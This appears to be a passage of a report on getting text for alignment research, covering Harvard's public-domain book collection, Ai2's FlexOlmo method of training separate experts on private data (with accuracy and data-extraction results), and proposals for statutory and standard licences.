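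### Harvard's public-domain books

Libraries can also release out-of-copyright text. In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard published Institutional Books, a collection of almost a million public-domain books that Harvard's library had begun digitising with Google in 2006. It contains 242 billion tokens, about 4% as many as Ettinger and colleagues used to pretrain Olmo 3. According to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025), HathiTrust's rights database confirmed the legal status of more than 93% of the works automatically.

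The books are free of copyright, but users must give their contact details and agree not to use the collection commercially, redistribute it or share a derivative that could replace it. Open Future defends these conditions as a way to build a community around the collection and to make large AI companies negotiate.

The terms are only a minor nuisance for an alignment experiment, because a university could publish a list of the books it removed, as it could with FineWeb, instead of the altered collection. The age of the books is a bigger drawback. Researchers could use them to test whether nineteenth-century novels affect a model's values, but not as a replacement for recent fiction or journalism.

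### How FlexOlmo joins separately trained parts

Ai2's FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets the owner of a text train on it without showing it to anyone else. It uses a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary language model has a feedforward network, which processes one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts model has several of these networks, called experts, in each layer, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

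Ai2 first trained an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text, which took three days on 512 H100s. Each data owner starts from a copy of that model and duplicates its feedforward networks, so that every layer has two experts. The owner freezes one expert in each layer, along with the rest of the public model, and trains the other on private text for 50 billion tokens. Training every owner's expert alongside the same frozen one makes the experts compatible with one another. The model averaged 46.7% across 24 tests with this coordination and 38.8% without it.

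The owner also produces a list of numbers, $r_i$, that represents the private text. It begins as an average of numerical summaries of sample documents and changes slightly during training. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of a token, expert $i$ gets the score $r_i \cdot x$, which is high when the token fits that owner's text. The output of the layer is

$$y=\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} w_i\, M_i(x),$$

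where $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the sum covers the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and a higher score gives a larger weight $w_i$.

Ai2 combines the experts by placing them side by side and stacking their lists of numbers to form the router. No one has to train on the combined text. Each expert's score has so far been compared only with the public expert's, so Shi and colleagues apply a small penalty to it to keep the router from choosing that expert too readily. They can also fine-tune the router on public documents that resemble the private ones. An owner can withdraw by having their expert and its list removed. Ai2 (2025) quotes Ali Farhadi, its chief executive at the time, as saying that owners could opt out "without any major damage". But this works only while Ai2 controls the model, because nobody can recall copies of the parameters after their release.

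The method worked well in tests of ability. Adding seven experts raised the average score across 31 tasks from 42.4% to 52.4%, a relative gain of 24%. (The paper reports an average relative gain of 41%, presumably calculated another way.) In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8%. A model trained on all the text together averaged 46.3% with the same amount of computing and 51.5% with twice as much.

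Shi and colleagues simulated closed datasets with text they already had, taking the news and creative writing from DCLM and the Reddit posts from Dolma, so none of the experts was trained on a publisher's private archive. They also didn't test the model's values.

FlexOlmo would make some alignment experiments very easy, such as asking a model about moral dilemmas with a newspaper's expert switched on and then again with it switched off. When Shi and colleagues removed their news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. However, switching off an expert removes parameters as well as the influence of the text, so a fair comparison would need another expert trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The router might also rarely select the news expert for questions about an AI's conduct, and the test would then miss any values that expert had learned. Finally,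 FlexOlmo adds experts to a finished public model, so it can't show how the text would have affected a model trained on it from the start of pretraining.

Researchers could alter the archive only with the owner's help. The owner would have to run their filter and train a new expert on the result, which would cost roughly $7,000 in chip time at the H100 price that Teke gives. Another group could repeat the experiment only if the owner agreed to do the same work again.

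Owners might worry that the published parameters will leak their data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from their mathematics dataset, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and had it try ten times to continue the text. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. A model trained on the mathematics text reproduced 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo 0.7%, and a model not trained on them 0.1%. These rates are low, but a publisher with a million articles might still object if several thousand could be extracted. For sensitive text, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one document can affect the model. Differential privacy could also help the operators of secure rooms decide whether to release a model.

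### Statutory and standard licences

Governments could also create a statutory licence of the kind Peukert proposes, which rights holders could not refuse. In December 2025, a working paper from an Indian government department proposed one for AI training that would cover all lawfully accessed works. Developers would pay royalties once they commercialised their systems, so a university that never sold its model might owe nothing. A government agency would collect the royalties and pass them to rights holders through their collecting societies. The consultation closed in February 2026, and the UK government reported in March that it was unclear how India would proceed.

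Kristelia García, writing in the same ProMarket series as Sag and Peukert, proposes a more limited version. A publisher could sell exclusive access to one AI company for about six months, after which anyone could license the same text at a rate set by a public body. The rate would be deliberately unattractive, to encourage publishers to make better deals voluntarily. However, only an exclusive deal would trigger the licence. García describes the agreements with Reddit and the New York Times as exclusive, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas recorded the Times's deal with Amazon as non-exclusive, and Reddit has licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI. If they are right, García's licence would make very little text available. Publishers could also avoid the licence by selling to two companies.

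Rights holders mostly want to keep the power to refuse use of their work. In the UK consultation, 81% of respondents preferred requiring developers to get a licence in all cases, although most responses came from the creative industries. The British Copyright Council argued that a broad copyright exception would break an international rule that exceptions must be confined to special cases, leave the normal market for a work intact and not unreasonably harm its owner. A statutory fee would compensate owners for some of the harm, but they would still lose control over who uses their work. The government also notes that many owners and developers prefer exclusive deals, and that a price everyone considered fair would be hard to find.

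A proposal from the Glasgow centre would suit universities better. It would require licences only when a product reaches the market, not for research and development. Few universities would sell their models, but the law would have to specify what happens when a company downloads one and uses it in a product.

Voluntary standard contracts need no new law. The UK government doesn't intend to intervene in the licensing market yet, but it is looking at ways to open up valuable datasets, including a planned marketplace called the Creative Content Exchange. For alignment research, the terms of a standard contract would matter as much as the price. The contract would have to let a university alter the text, publish the trained model and keep the data after the project ends. If a publisher refused to let the text circulate, it could keep a fixed copy in a secure room, where other groups could repeat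 the experiment.
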